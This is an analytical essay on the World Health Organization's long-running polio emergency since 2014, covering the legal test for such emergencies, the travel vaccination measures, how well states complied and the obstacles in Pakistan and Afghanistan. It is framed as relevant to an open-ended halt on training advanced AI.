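# The Polio Emergency Since 2014 and What It Implies for an Open-Ended AI Halt

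## Polio, the International Health Regulations and the 2014 declaration

Poliomyelitis (polio) is a viral disease that can paralyse a child for life, and governments have been trying to eradicate it since 1988. On 5 May 2014 the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, declared its international spread a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is meant for acute crises, and the measures that come with it lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The polio measures have been extended repeatedly, and the emergency is now in its thirteenth year. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have developers stop training the most capable systems once a defined danger sign appears. Such a halt could also continue with no foreseeable end, so the polio emergency is relevant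 to whether an exceptional measure remains effective when it lasts for years.

### How the virus travels

Polio mainly affects children under five. According to WHO's *Poliomyelitis (polio)*, the virus spreads from person to person mostly by the faecal-oral route, and less often through contaminated water or food. An infected child sheds the virus in stool, and other people swallow it from unwashed hands or sewage-contaminated water. It multiplies in the intestine and can then invade the nervous system and cause paralysis. Soghaier, Saeed and Zaman (2015), in *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014*, put the average number of people infected by one carrier at six, compared with two for Ebola.

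Most people infected with poliovirus never know it. Fewer than 1% of infections cause paralysis (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025, *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*), so each paralysed child represents more than a hundred infections. The virus can therefore circulate in a country for months before a single case appears, and a healthy adult can carry it across a border with no noticeable symptoms. To detect these hidden infections, health agencies test sewage, which contains virus shed by people without symptoms. Laboratories then sequence a stretch of about 900 genetic letters that codes for part of the virus's shell. That stretch changes by roughly 1.1% a year, so virologists can work out which country the virus came from and about how long it has been circulating undetected.

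Wild poliovirus is the naturally occurring form. It once came in three types, but nobody has detected wild type 2 since 1999 or wild type 3 since 2012, so only type 1 remains. Vaccine-derived poliovirus descends from the live but weakened virus in the oral vaccine. The other polio vaccine is an injection of killed virus, which cannot spread. Children who swallow the oral vaccine shed the weakened virus for a while. It dies out where most people nearby are immune, but where few are, it can pass from child to child for long enough to recover the ability to spread and paralyse.

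In April 2016 the eradication programme removed type 2 from the routine oral vaccine because wild type 2 virus no longer circulated. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus continued, however, and Wassilak and colleagues report that some poorly run vaccination campaigns against them, which used a live type 2 vaccine, started new ones. Wild and vaccine-derived viruses both spread where vaccinators miss too many children.

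### Who declares an emergency, and on what test

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules for how states report and respond to disease threats that cross borders. They took their present form in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* lists 196 States Parties, including all 194 WHO members. States must notify WHO of even a single case of wild polio, smallpox, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, but notification does not automatically lead to an emergency declaration.

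Only the Director-General can declare a PHEIC. Before doing so, he or she convenes an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whom WHO picks from a standing roster to suit the event. Under Article 48 of the regulations (reproduced in WHO 2023), the committee provides "its views", at the Director-General's request, on whether an event constitutes a PHEIC and on when one should end. These views are advisory, and the Director-General also weighs what the affected states report, the risk to health and the risk of international spread.

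The legal definition, which Soghaier and colleagues quote in full, is a single sentence, and each part of it matters for polio.

The definition starts with "an extraordinary event", which could be a release of chemicals or radioactive material as well as an outbreak. The regulations leave "extraordinary" undefined, although WHO has described a PHEIC as a situation that is serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected. The event must also be one that "is determined" to meet the rest of the test, so somebody has to make that decision, and no number of cases or deaths triggers a declaration automatically.

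The second element is "a public health risk to other States through the international spread of disease", so a disaster that stays inside one country does not qualify, however many people it kills. The last element is that the event should "potentially require a coordinated international response". Because of the word "potentially", the Director-General need only judge that joint action may be necessary.

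Under the definition of a PHEIC, an event does not have to be new, and it does not stop qualifying after some number of months. A PHEIC looks brief because of the temporary recommendations that accompany it, which tell states how to limit the spread. *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, from the American Society of International Law, contrasts these with standing recommendations, which are for the long-term management of a continuing risk. Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, while the regulations do not specify how long standing ones last.

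Temporary and standing recommendations are both defined as "non-binding" advice. Two of the amendments that WHO (2023) put before a review committee would have deleted "non-binding" from the definitions, but the word remained. States are therefore legally bound by the regulations but may lawfully decline to follow the emergency measures recommended under them. Later amendments added a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, but polio has never been a candidate for it. According to WHO, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025.

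### The spread of 2013 and 2014

In 1988, WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership of WHO, UNICEF, Rotary and others that runs and funds the campaign, missed that target, but the number of countries with endemic wild virus kept falling. Wassilak and colleagues count 20 in 2000, ten in 2001, six in 2003 and, by 2014, only Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan. India reported its last wild case in 2011. From January 2012 until the early months of 2013, wild virus almost stopped crossing borders.

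Poliovirus began spreading internationally again around May 2013, according to *International polio spread triggers WHO emergency declaration*, a report by CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Wassilak and colleagues list five long-distance importations in 2013 and 2014. Virus from Nigeria reached Somalia and moved on to Ethiopia and Kenya. Virus from Pakistan reached Syria, then in civil war, and spread from there to Iraq. Pakistani virus also reached Egypt, Israel and the Palestinian territories, where extensive sewage sampling showed it circulating silently. A strain of Nigerian origin crossed from Cameroon into Equatorial Guinea, and a single random sewage sample later showed that virus from Equatorial Guinea had reached Brazil. Investigators found no transmission in the countries between source and destination in any of the five importations.

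The timing of the spread alarmed WHO as much as the distances. Polio normally spreads little from January to April and much more from May or June onwards. Yet in the first four months of 2014, wild virus spread from Pakistan to Afghanistan, from Syria to Iraq and from Cameroon to Equatorial Guinea. Syria and Cameroon had only recently imported the virus themselves. When the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *WHO convenes International Health Regulations Emergency Committee on polio* (2014) announced that April that experts would meet, ten countries had active transmission, seven of which had previously been free of polio.

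The committee met by teleconference for nine and a half hours over 28 and 29 April. Nine of the ten infected states, all but Iraq, described their situation in the opening session. According to WHO (2014), the members agreed unanimously that the conditions for a PHEIC existed. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, accepted their assessment and made the declaration on 5 May. Some accounts date the declaration to 28 April, the day the committee first convened. It was the second PHEIC, after the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. By August, Ebola in West Africa had become the third, and two were in force together for the first time.

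In her temporary recommendations, Chan asked Pakistan, Cameroon and Syria, which were then exporting the virus, to ensure that residents were vaccinated against polio before travelling abroad. She asked the other seven states to encourage such vaccination.

The recommendations were valid for three months, but a state could drop the measures only after at least six months without a new export, or twelve if it could not document good vaccination work. Chan gave this mismatch as one of her reasons for asking the committee to reassess the situation in three months. The first extension was therefore foreseeable on the day of the declaration. The statement set criteria for when an individual state could stop, but no condition for ending the emergency as a whole.

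### Why an old disease counted as extraordinary

The polio situation in the spring of 2014 was not remarkable by the disease's historical standards. Between 2003 and 2012, wild virus from Nigeria repeatedly spread to neighbouring countries. WHO declared no emergency, though it had the power to do so for the last several of those years. Polio had been declining for decades, and an effective vaccine existed.

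WHO's statement instead compared the exports of 2014 with the "near-cessation" of international spread just before them. It also warned that if the spread continued, the world could fail to eradicate a serious vaccine-preventable disease. On this reasoning, the event was extraordinary because eradication had seemed close and was now in danger. PAHO's *Polio declared public health emergency of international concern under International Health Regulations* (2014), the notice that WHO's regional office for the Americas published on the day of the declaration, gives the same two grounds, the approaching high season and the possible failure of the eradication plan.

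Two other points in the statement bear on the rest of the legal test. Many polio-free states were in conflict, their routine vaccination had collapsed, and they would have found it very hard to respond if the virus returned, which made the risk to other states concrete. Countries acting separately might also do less to stop the spread than a joint response would.

This seems to me a defensible application of the definition, but an awkward one. If the baseline is the end of polio that everybody expects soon, every export of the virus is a departure from it, and the committee can keep finding the situation extraordinary until polio is eradicated or eradication is no longer the goal. Wassilak and colleagues recall that in 2014 people in the field expected to succeed within years.

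Some observers think the legal test was secondary. In *Achieving the end game*, a study of polio policy in Pakistan, Shakeel, Brown and colleagues (2019) write that WHO issued the declaration "primarily to catalyze political advocacy around polio", and to be able to issue temporary recommendations. This is their interpretation, and they cite no internal record for it, but the recommendations give it some support. WHO's first recommendation to all ten infected states was that the head of state or government declare polio a national public health emergency, a step that publicly commits a politician but does not itself vaccinate anyone. A declaration can serve advocacy and still meet the legal definition, so this interpretation does not make the emergency improper. It does suggest judging the emergency later by whether governments kept paying attention.

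### Jooma's objection and the case for the measure

The sharpest contemporary criticism came from a Pakistani medical journal, where Jooma (2014) argued in *Polio Travel Restrictions* that the travel measure owed less to science than to donors' disillusionment over repeatedly missed eradication targets. He thought WHO was showing its funders that it was serious. As evidence he cited a November 2012 speech in which Chan spoke of the need to "keep the pressure on governments" of the remaining endemic countries.

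His scientific objection was that documented cases of air travellers carrying the virus were rare, although more than 50,000 passengers a week were leaving Pakistan's airports. The people who had carried it abroad, especially into Afghanistan, had gone mainly by land. He therefore thought that vaccinating every air passenger was out of proportion, and that it punished the whole country for what was happening in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where the Taliban had kept vaccinators out for two years. He expected Pakistan to lose business travellers and standing as a result, and he recalled the H1N1 declaration of 2009, which he regarded as a costly false alarm.

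WHO acknowledged in its own statement that much international spread crosses land borders. But the small number of documented air carriers is weak evidence that air travel rarely spreads polio, because more than 99% of infections cause no paralysis and a silent carrier who arrives by plane goes unrecorded. Pakistani virus had also reached Syria, Egypt and Israel without any sign of transmission in between, which fits air travel at least as well as overland travel but is not conclusive.

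Jooma's complaint that WHO singled out Pakistan is true only among the three endemic countries, since Cameroon and Syria, both re-infected, faced identical requests. He also calls the measure mandatory. Legally it was a recommendation, although the effect is much the same for a traveller turned back at an airport for lacking a certificate.

The claim about donors is the hardest to assess. A speech about pressure on governments, given a year and a half before the declaration, is consistent with the claim but also with other explanations. Frustration over deadlines was certainly real, and not only among donors. Soghaier and colleagues, two of whom worked for the health ministries of Sudan and Afghanistan, noted that the repeated extensions had become a reason to doubt that international efforts were serious. Jooma's point about ownership may be more durable. Health workers in Pakistan saw the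 campaign as WHO's and did not commit to it as they would to their own, and some people doubted whether district officials wanted polio gone if the donors' money would go with it. Jooma wanted the government to buy the vaccine itself, as India had done from 2010, and to combine vaccination with clean water and covered sewers. He warned that Pakistan would otherwise be the last place on earth with endemic polio, and twelve years later it and Afghanistan are the only countries where the disease is still endemic.

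Shakeel and colleagues report that confirmed wild cases in Pakistan fell from 306 in 2014 to 54 in 2015, and that in 2015 and 2016 wild virus crossed no border except the one between Pakistan and Afghanistan. Supporters of the declaration can cite these results, but better vaccination inside Pakistan could also explain them, and Shakeel and colleagues attribute the decline in cases mainly to vaccination. Because the declaration covered every infected country at once, no comparison can separate its effect from that of vaccination.

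### From the declaration to the 46th meeting

The emergency that began in 2014 concerned wild virus alone. Wassilak and colleagues date the inclusion of vaccine-derived virus to the committee's report of May 2015. The title of that month's statement, as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 9 May 2015]* (2015) reprints it, still referred only to "wild poliovirus", so the change of scope came before the change of name. By November 2016 the committee was reviewing both kinds and concluding that the spread of "poliovirus", with no adjective, remained a PHEIC. On its *Public Health Emergency status* page the GPEI now describes even the 2014 declaration in those broader terms. The main dates are these:

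- 5 May 2014: Chan declares the emergency.
- 31 July 2014: the committee holds its second meeting. Equatorial Guinea now sits among the exporting states, according to Infection Control Today's *WHO Issues Statement on the International Spread of Wild Poliovirus* (2014).
- May 2015: WHO publishes the statement of the fifth meeting, from which Wassilak and colleagues date the inclusion of vaccine-derived virus.
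- November 2016: the committee unanimously advises another three months, in the statement that the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *POLIO [to 26 November 2106]* (2016) excerpts.
- November 2018: WHO extends what is by then a four-year-old emergency. Ravindran (2018), in *WHO says international spread of polio still a public health emergency*, reports that cases have doubled in Afghanistan.
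- November 2021: the 30th meeting takes note of "cautious optimism" about the two remaining endemic countries, while three more countries report vaccine-derived virus, according to WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*.
- 1 October 2025: the 43rd meeting works towards certifying the eradication of wild virus by 2027 and the elimination of vaccine-derived type 2 by 2029, the targets in WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025).
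- 14 January 2026: the 44th meeting takes place, and WHO keeps the PHEIC in force, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026) records.
- 14 May 2026: the 45th meeting takes place, the date coming from WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).
- 21 August 2026: a further three months of temporary recommendations begin. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) puts the year's wild cases so far at four, three of them in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan.
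- 30 September 2026: the committee meets for the 46th time.

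## What infected states are told to do, and whether they do it

Each extension of the emergency renews a list of requests to governments. WHO now sorts countries by the type of poliovirus that laboratories have detected there, whereas in 2014 it separated exporting states from other infected ones. WHO's *Statement of the forty fourth meeting of the polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) contains the version of the list that took effect on 1 March 2026, and the Director-General has since extended the measures.

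### The requests

The strict requests go to states with wild virus or with vaccine-derived virus of type 1 or type 3. In early 2026 there were eleven. Afghanistan, Pakistan and Germany had wild virus, and Algeria, Cameroon, Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Djibouti, Guinea, Israel and Laos had the vaccine-derived types. WHO's main requests to them are these:

- The head of state or government should declare that stopping polio transmission is a national public health emergency, and keep that status for as long as the response requires it.
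- All residents, and visitors who stay longer than four weeks, should receive a dose of polio vaccine between four weeks and 12 months before they travel abroad. Anyone who has to leave sooner should receive a dose by the time of departure.
- The government should give these travellers an International Certificate of Vaccination or Prophylaxis, the "yellow card" that the IHR prescribe.
- Officials should stop any resident without proof of vaccination from leaving the country, whether by road, air or sea.
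- The government should report regularly to the Director-General on how it is applying the travel measures.

The same states should also strengthen routine immunization, keep surveillance sensitive and vaccinate people who cross land borders.

WHO asks less of states with vaccine-derived type 2 virus, although that type caused 192 of the 202 vaccine-derived cases counted for 2025. The type 2 list had 26 entries, seven of which were also on the strict list. WHO asks a state that has imported the virus but has no local spread to declare a national emergency and investigate urgently. If the virus is spreading locally, WHO also asks the government to encourage travellers to get a dose of the injected vaccine and to give them a document recording it, but does not ask it to stop anyone from leaving.

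This difference does not match the risk, since the committee judged types 1 and 3 considerably less likely than type 2 to spread internationally. WHO does not explain the difference, but the choice of vaccine may be part of the reason. Live type 2 vaccine can itself start outbreaks, so travellers can only be given the injected vaccine.

Another watch list named 18 recently infected countries and territories, among them Spain, Finland and Kenya. WHO asks them to improve vaccination and surveillance but makes no request about travellers. A country joins the list about 13 months after its last detection of poliovirus and leaves it a year later.

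WHO's instructions to infected states have changed less than the list of states. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *To Protect Progress, WHO Declares Polio Spread Public Health Emergency*, the original text of May 2014 asked states to declare a national emergency, ensure that travellers had a vaccine dose before each foreign journey, and give them the yellow vaccination certificate. In November 2014 the emergency committee asked Pakistan to stop travellers without proof of vaccination at departure. WHO's *Statement of the twenty-fifth polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) shows that by June 2020 this request covered every state on the strict list. The number of infected states rose from ten in May 2014 to 22 in June 2020 and 30 in early 2026, mostly because the emergency had come to include vaccine-derived virus.

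Two sewage samples taken in Hamburg, Germany, in October 2025 contained wild poliovirus that sequencing linked to Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. Later samples contained none, and Germany had no paralytic cases. Read literally, the recommendations still called for the head of government to declare polio a national emergency and for border officials to stop residents from leaving the country without proof of a recent vaccine dose. WHO does not record whether Germany did either.

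### Pressure without penalties

A state that ignores these non-binding requests faces no penalty, and travellers have to comply only if their own government makes it a requirement. Wallace, Seward and Pallansch (2014), writing for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told American doctors in *Interim CDC Guidance for Polio Vaccination for Travel* that exit requirements could be mandatory "if implemented by a country".

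Other governments can also apply pressure. In January 2014, four months before the declaration, India decided to require polio vaccination of all travellers arriving from infected countries. *Potential for international spread of wild poliovirus via travelers*, a modelling study, estimates that the rule would affect about 233,800 travellers a year from seven countries. A Pakistani who needs a certificate to enter India has a reason to get one whatever Pakistan's government does. CDC likewise asked American doctors to give an extra dose to certain patients planning a long stay in any of the ten infected countries, and to record it on the yellow card, so that those patients could meet the rules when leaving those countries.

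In November 2014 the committee tried to use the threat of such entry rules to press Pakistan. Meeting by electronic correspondence from 2 to 7 November, it found that the risk of spread from Pakistan had grown since July. *Tabs on travellers*, in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reports that the committee wanted month-by-month figures for travellers vaccinated and travellers stopped before its next meeting. If Pakistan could not carry out the travel measures in full by then, the committee would consider further steps such as screening at entry, according to Down To Earth's *WHO raises alarm over new cases of crossborder transmission of poliovirus*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn called this an ultimatum and described the health authorities as in denial about it, since the minister, Saira Afzal Tarar, had played it down.

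The threat seems to have lapsed, since neither the 2020 nor the 2026 recommendations ask other states to screen arrivals. But publicity about it has continued. In August 2026 Daily Pakistan described an extension of the recommendations as "another three months of international travel restrictions", although WHO itself cannot impose them.

### A resident of Karachi flies abroad

Suppose a woman who lives in Karachi has booked a flight for 1 December 2026. If everybody follows the recommendations, her journey goes like this:

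1. She is a resident of a state with wild virus, so the measure covers her, whatever her age and however many doses she had as a child. It does not cover a tourist leaving Karachi after three weeks, who could also be carrying the virus.
2. She needs a dose of oral or injected vaccine between 1 December 2025 and 3 November 2026.
3. The vaccinator enters the dose on her certificate. Certificates issued since 19 September 2025 have to follow a new model, if the amended regulations apply to the state.
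4. At the airport an official checks the certificate and, if she has none, should not let her leave.
5. On arrival nobody need check again, unless the country she is visiting has an entry rule of its own.

The vaccination rule for travellers can fail at several points. For example, a traveller who books only a week ahead can take a dose on the day she flies and leave with a valid certificate. WHO says only that such a dose "will still provide benefit, particularly for frequent travelers". Immunity takes time to build, and a dose at the airport cannot clear an infection already in her intestine. The official at the gate still lets her through, as he would a traveller vaccinated well before the trip.

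She might also go by road to Afghanistan. The same rule applies on paper, but much of the movement between the two countries, including that of undocumented migrants returning to Afghanistan, is hard to police. The committee asks states to track the proportion of travellers found to be unvaccinated after crossing, so it evidently expects some to get through. Land crossings matter because, as Jooma argued in 2014, people travelling by land had carried most of Pakistan's exported virus.

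Paper certificates can be forged, but neither the 2020 nor the 2026 statement mentions forgery, so its extent is unknown. The documented problem in 2014 was that Pakistan could not issue enough genuine certificates. An official told The Express Tribune that the country had no one trained to issue them to international standards, and that buying the vaccine would take time.

The modelling study on travellers estimated that 20 infected people entered India in 2014 among about 380,600 travellers, or one in 19,000, and that most likely none of the 20 had symptoms. At that rate, the 50,000 passengers whom Jooma counted leaving Pakistan's airports each week would include two or three carriers. This calculation is crude because the estimate covers one destination and several countries of origin. It supports Jooma's view that nearly every dose goes to somebody who is not infected, but it also suggests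 that carriers fly regularly and almost nobody notices them.

### What states have done since 2014

Pakistan acted within weeks. On 13 May 2014 its health ministry and WHO jointly announced that every traveller leaving the country would need a polio certificate from 1 June (Wasif 2014, *Polio-related travel restrictions*). WHO had agreed to delay the requirement until then at the government's request. Wallace and colleagues found the exit rule in place by 12 June, when CDC was still waiting for the other exporting states to introduce theirs. According to Infection Control Today, all four exporting states (Cameroon, Equatorial Guinea, Pakistan and Syria) reported to the committee on 31 July on their national emergency declarations and measures for travellers.

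By early 2016 the committee saw "strong progress" both in interrupting wild virus and in applying the recommendations, according to WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting*, with written updates from Afghanistan, Guinea and Pakistan. Implementation varied by state, however. *Modeling the costs and benefits of temporary recommendations for poliovirus exporting countries* follows five states that received the recommendations because of wild virus between May 2014 and the end of 2016. Only Pakistan, Afghanistan and Cameroon gave WHO evidence of substantive implementation, and Pakistan did the most. Equatorial Guinea and Syria, which was at war, gave no such evidence.

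There is no public count of travellers vaccinated because of the emergency. The committee asked Pakistan for monthly figures in 2014, but its 2020 and 2026 statements give no number of travellers vaccinated or stopped for any state. The nearest published figure is from Shakeel and colleagues, who report that 1.26 million children were vaccinated in 2017 at 373 permanent transit points in Pakistan, such as bus stops, railway stations and highways. But those posts are meant to reach children whom house visits miss, and most of the families passing through them are not going abroad.

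In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic partly interrupted the travel measures, though the emergency formally remained in force. On 23 June the committee noted that many states had closed their borders and "may not currently be able to enforce the Temporary Recommendations in all places". It asked them to stay ready to resume as soon as possible. Only four states reported by teleconference, and to reduce the burden on the others the committee asked nine to report in writing. It still extended the recommendations, and judged that the risk of international spread might be the highest since 2014. Closed borders could limit the spread for a while, but postponed vaccination campaigns would leave more children susceptible when travel resumed.

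The record on national emergency declarations is even thinner. In January 2026 the committee noted that its request for them had "not been implemented consistently", but it named no state that had declared late or not at all, and it gave no dates that would show how late the declarations came. It then urged infected countries to give "due consideration" to a declaration, which is weaker wording than the recommendation itself.

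The evidence allows only a rough comparison between the early years and the later ones:

| | 2014–2016 | June 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected states on WHO's lists | 10 (May 2014) | 22 | 30 |
| States whose situation the committee heard about | 4 in July 2014, 3 in early 2016 | 4 by teleconference, 9 asked to write | 7 |
| Vaccination of travellers | 3 of 5 states with wild virus showed substantive action | Partly unenforceable | No assessment |
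| National emergency declarations | The 4 exporting states reported on theirs | No count | Inconsistent |
| Travellers vaccinated or stopped | Committee asked Pakistan for monthly figures | No figures | No figures |

The table does not show that compliance has fallen. The committee chooses which states it hears from, so a smaller share of states reporting may mean only that the committee invited fewer. The lists also include different kinds of states now. In 2014 they consisted mostly of states with established wild virus, while the 2026 lists included Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. A government that has found a few positive sewage samples has little reason to declare a national emergency, and would have had little reason in the first year either.

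Infected states may also see little point in one more declaration. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, had already declared the completion of eradication a programmatic emergency in 2012. The News International's *Polio progress remarkable but fragile* reports that a WHO regional subcommittee later called the circulation of any poliovirus in the Eastern Mediterranean a "regional public health emergency". Pakistan is therefore covered by a global, a regional and a programmatic emergency, and it also has a series of national emergency action plans. A WHO report quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Wild poliovirus transmission persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* describes the aim of the 2024–2025 plan as "restoring an emergency posture". This suggests that the sense of urgency had slipped, though one phrase in a planning document is weak evidence.

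### Whether the travel measures work

A state can comply with the travel measures and still export the virus. The modelling study of the temporary recommendations found no known new outbreak from the five states in the first years after May 2014, whereas imported wild virus had regularly started outbreaks in polio-free countries in the decade before. The study gives three possible reasons: there was less wild virus to export, polio-free countries may have kept their populations better immunised, and vaccinating travellers may have worked. The recommendations may also have helped reduce the amount of wild virus by pushing governments to vaccinate more children at home.

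The good record ended when wild virus descended from a Pakistani strain paralysed children in Malawi and Mozambique in 2021 and 2022. In 2025 Afghan virus reached Hamburg. The recommendations were in force throughout, but these exports do not prove the measure useless, since nobody knows how many others it prevented. The committee noted an apparent fall in transmission across the Afghan–Pakistani border in 2025, but linked this to reduced movement of people and did not credit vaccination at the crossings.

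### Karachi: good figures and a persistent virus

Pakistan is probably the best example of a state that does what the committee asks. It held five nationwide vaccination rounds in 2025. In January 2026 the committee praised the direct involvement of the prime minister and the federal health minister. It also noted high reported vaccination coverage and high pass rates in surveys that pass or fail each area by checking a small sample of its children.

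Yet the virus stayed in Karachi. The city reported no paralysed child in 2025, but its sewage kept testing positive. Most of the viruses found there were genetically related to one another, which suggested transmission within the city more than repeated arrivals from outside. If vaccinators had been reaching as many children as their records showed, the virus should have run out of hosts.

An audit of the Karachi programme found that the available data did not measure campaign quality accurately enough to identify problems or guide decisions, and that teams were missing more children than the data indicated. The committee judged that the number of missed children and the overestimate of coverage were enough to explain why the virus persisted.

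A state may drop the travel measures after six months without new infections if it can also document "high quality eradication activities" in all infected and high-risk areas. In Karachi the programme had documents of that kind and they were wrong. Sewage tests guard against this, because a state that still finds virus cannot meet the six-month condition, even if its documents are good. The tests offer less protection where laboratories cannot test the samples. From 12 October 2025, land border closures stopped Afghanistan's samples from reaching the reference laboratory in Islamabad, and the committee warned that its information about the country was incomplete.

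Pakistan responded to the audit. In May 2026 the committee saw encouraging signs in Karachi but thought them too recent to show that the programme could stop transmission there. It also cautioned against taking a fall in cases and positive samples as proof of quality, according to Daily Pakistan. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* reports that the programme's outside experts took a similar view and still considered the city one of Pakistan's most significant sources of virus.

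### Children whom vaccinators cannot reach

In Afghanistan the central problem is how children get the vaccine. House-to-house campaigns have not taken place since October 2024, so families have to bring their children to a vaccination site. The committee found that these site-to-site campaigns often fail to reach all children, the youngest in particular, and that very few women work as vaccinators. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) describes a father who travelled an hour to a hospital in Kandahar to have his four-year-old vaccinated, and points out that many parents cannot take the time off work. Memish and Ahmed met him in July 2026 while visiting with a delegation from the programme's oversight board. Within weeks, polio had paralysed several children in the same province.

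The Taliban have kept house-to-house vaccination suspended since October 2024, according to ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), although the committee attributes the halt to "security concerns". During their insurgency they restricted and at times banned vaccination in the areas they held, but they allowed national campaigns to resume after taking power in August 2021. In early November 2026 they launched a nationwide campaign for 12.8 million children under five. Afghanistan had by then recorded 42 wild polio cases that year, twice its 2025 total.

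In eastern Afghanistan, vaccination improved markedly in early 2025 and transmission declined significantly over the year, although the campaigns used fixed sites and did not go house to house. The south, where transmission was already intense, did not see the same improvement. The committee still regards nationwide house-to-house vaccination as the ideal for Afghanistan, and asks the programme to make the most of site-to-site campaigns in the meantime.

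Across the border in South Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in north-western Pakistan, the government wants to vaccinate every child but cannot get vaccinators to all of them. The area had the most intense transmission in Pakistan. In January 2026 the committee reported that more than 250,000 children there were unreached, mainly because of insecurity. Daily Pakistan reported about 250,000 in August, so there had been little visible progress.

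"Lack of access" therefore covers two situations. In South Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the government is willing but armed violence obstructs it, and another declaration from Islamabad would not make the roads safer. In southern Afghanistan, the authorities could change the policy themselves, but the recommendations carry no penalty that might persuade them to. The Taliban have kept the suspension through every extension since October 2024.

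### Fatigue compared with other explanations

Most of the obstacles to vaccination, including the Taliban's exclusion of vaccinators from parts of Pakistan's tribal areas, already existed in 2014, which suggests that fatigue among governments and families was not the main reason the emergency weakened. Pakistani government data cited by Shakeel and colleagues attribute more than 40% of 116 wild polio cases in 2014 to families who refused the vaccine. Part of the mistrust dated from 2011, when the US Central Intelligence Agency ran a fake hepatitis B vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. In 2020 the committee's reasons for extending the emergency included unreachable children in Afghanistan and growing resistance to the programme, and in 2026 it again cited insecurity and vaccine hesitancy.

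Progress has also risen and fallen, which steady weariness does not explain well. Transmission in Pakistan fell sharply in the first three years of the emergency, but the virus had spread again by 2020. In 2025 transmission declined around Peshawar and Quetta but continued in Karachi and South Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. These areas were under the same national government and the same emergency, so local access and the quality of the work explain the differences better than the age of the declaration does.

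Memish and Ahmed write that repeated campaigns "generate frustration where families lack reliable access to other basic services". On their account, the frustration comes from the campaigns and the lack of other care, so it would arise with or without an emergency declaration. Jooma gave a similar warning in 2014, that an unrelenting focus on polio could damage weak health services and arouse suspicion.

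The evidence that governments have grown weary is weaker and mixed. Inconsistent national declarations and the wish to restore an emergency posture would fit with governments having grown used to the emergency, but Pakistan's prime minister was personally involved in the programme in the emergency's twelfth year. A proper test would need the monthly figures that the committee requested from Pakistan in 2014, continued to the present and collected from other states too. A steady fall in the share of departing travellers with a valid dose, at airports where nothing else had changed, would be good evidence of fatigue.

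Fatigue is most plausible in Karachi. The committee's examples of areas that insecurity closes to vaccinators were South Khyber Pakhtunkhwa and southern Afghanistan, not Karachi. Vaccination teams were working in the city, but their records were too favourable. Staff who had run the same campaign many times may have stopped checking carefully. But officials under pressure to show high coverage have as much motive to overstate it in the first year as in the twelfth, and Jooma had already noticed weak commitment among health workers in 2014. In its summary of the audit, the committee reported how far the figures could mislead but not why they did.

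## How the emergency is renewed every three months

The Emergency Committee has met 46 times since 2014 because the temporary recommendations keep expiring. The emergency itself lasts until the Director-General declares it over.

### One review from start to finish

National surveillance teams and laboratories report polio cases and positive sewage samples to WHO throughout the year. For the January 2026 review, WHO staff counted vaccine-derived cases up to 31 December 2025, and the committee met by video on 14 January. Seven governments gave updates, including Afghanistan and Pakistan, which report at almost every review. Most of the others had recent developments to report. Laos and Namibia had announced new outbreaks since October, the virus in Namibia had come from Angola, and Germany had found wild poliovirus in Hamburg.

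The committee has nine members and an adviser, and eight of the members attended the meeting. Its chair is Helen Rees, who runs a research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Six of the nine appear to have served since the first meeting, according to WHO's membership page, *Poliovirus IHR Emergency Committee*. The regulations call for at least one expert nominated by an affected state, and Pakistan has had a member throughout. Three members also sit on the regional commissions that certify countries as free of polio. WHO disclosed this and found no conflict of interest.

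Since the amended regulations took effect in September 2025, the committee has had to consider both whether polio is a PHEIC and whether it is a pandemic emergency, which is a higher level of alarm. In January it concluded unanimously that polio was still a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. To qualify as a pandemic emergency, a disease must, among other things, be overwhelming health systems or be at high risk of doing so. WHO had counted 242 paralytic cases in all of 2025, wild and vaccine-derived combined. The committee then advised on which states belonged on which list and what WHO should ask of each.

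The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's assessment on 1 March, 46 days after the meeting. He extended the recommendations from that day, and WHO released the statement on 4 March, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

Waits of this length affect which states the measures reach in time. Hamburg's first positive sample dates from 7 October 2025, six days after the committee's autumn meeting. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative confirmed it on 10 November, the same day Tedros extended the recommendations based on that meeting. Germany therefore joined the strict list only on 1 March 2026, 145 days after the sample. A state needs six months without a positive sample before it can drop the travel measures. Germany's last positive sample was from 13 October, so that period would end on 13 April. Most of it had already passed when WHO began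 asking Germany to stop unvaccinated residents from leaving the country.

### The two time limits in Article 15

Under Article 15 of the regulations, temporary recommendations "shall automatically expire three months after their issuance", and the Director-General may extend them by up to three months at a time. WHO's Q&A page *International health regulations and emergency committees* links the repeated meetings of emergency committees to this automatic expiry.

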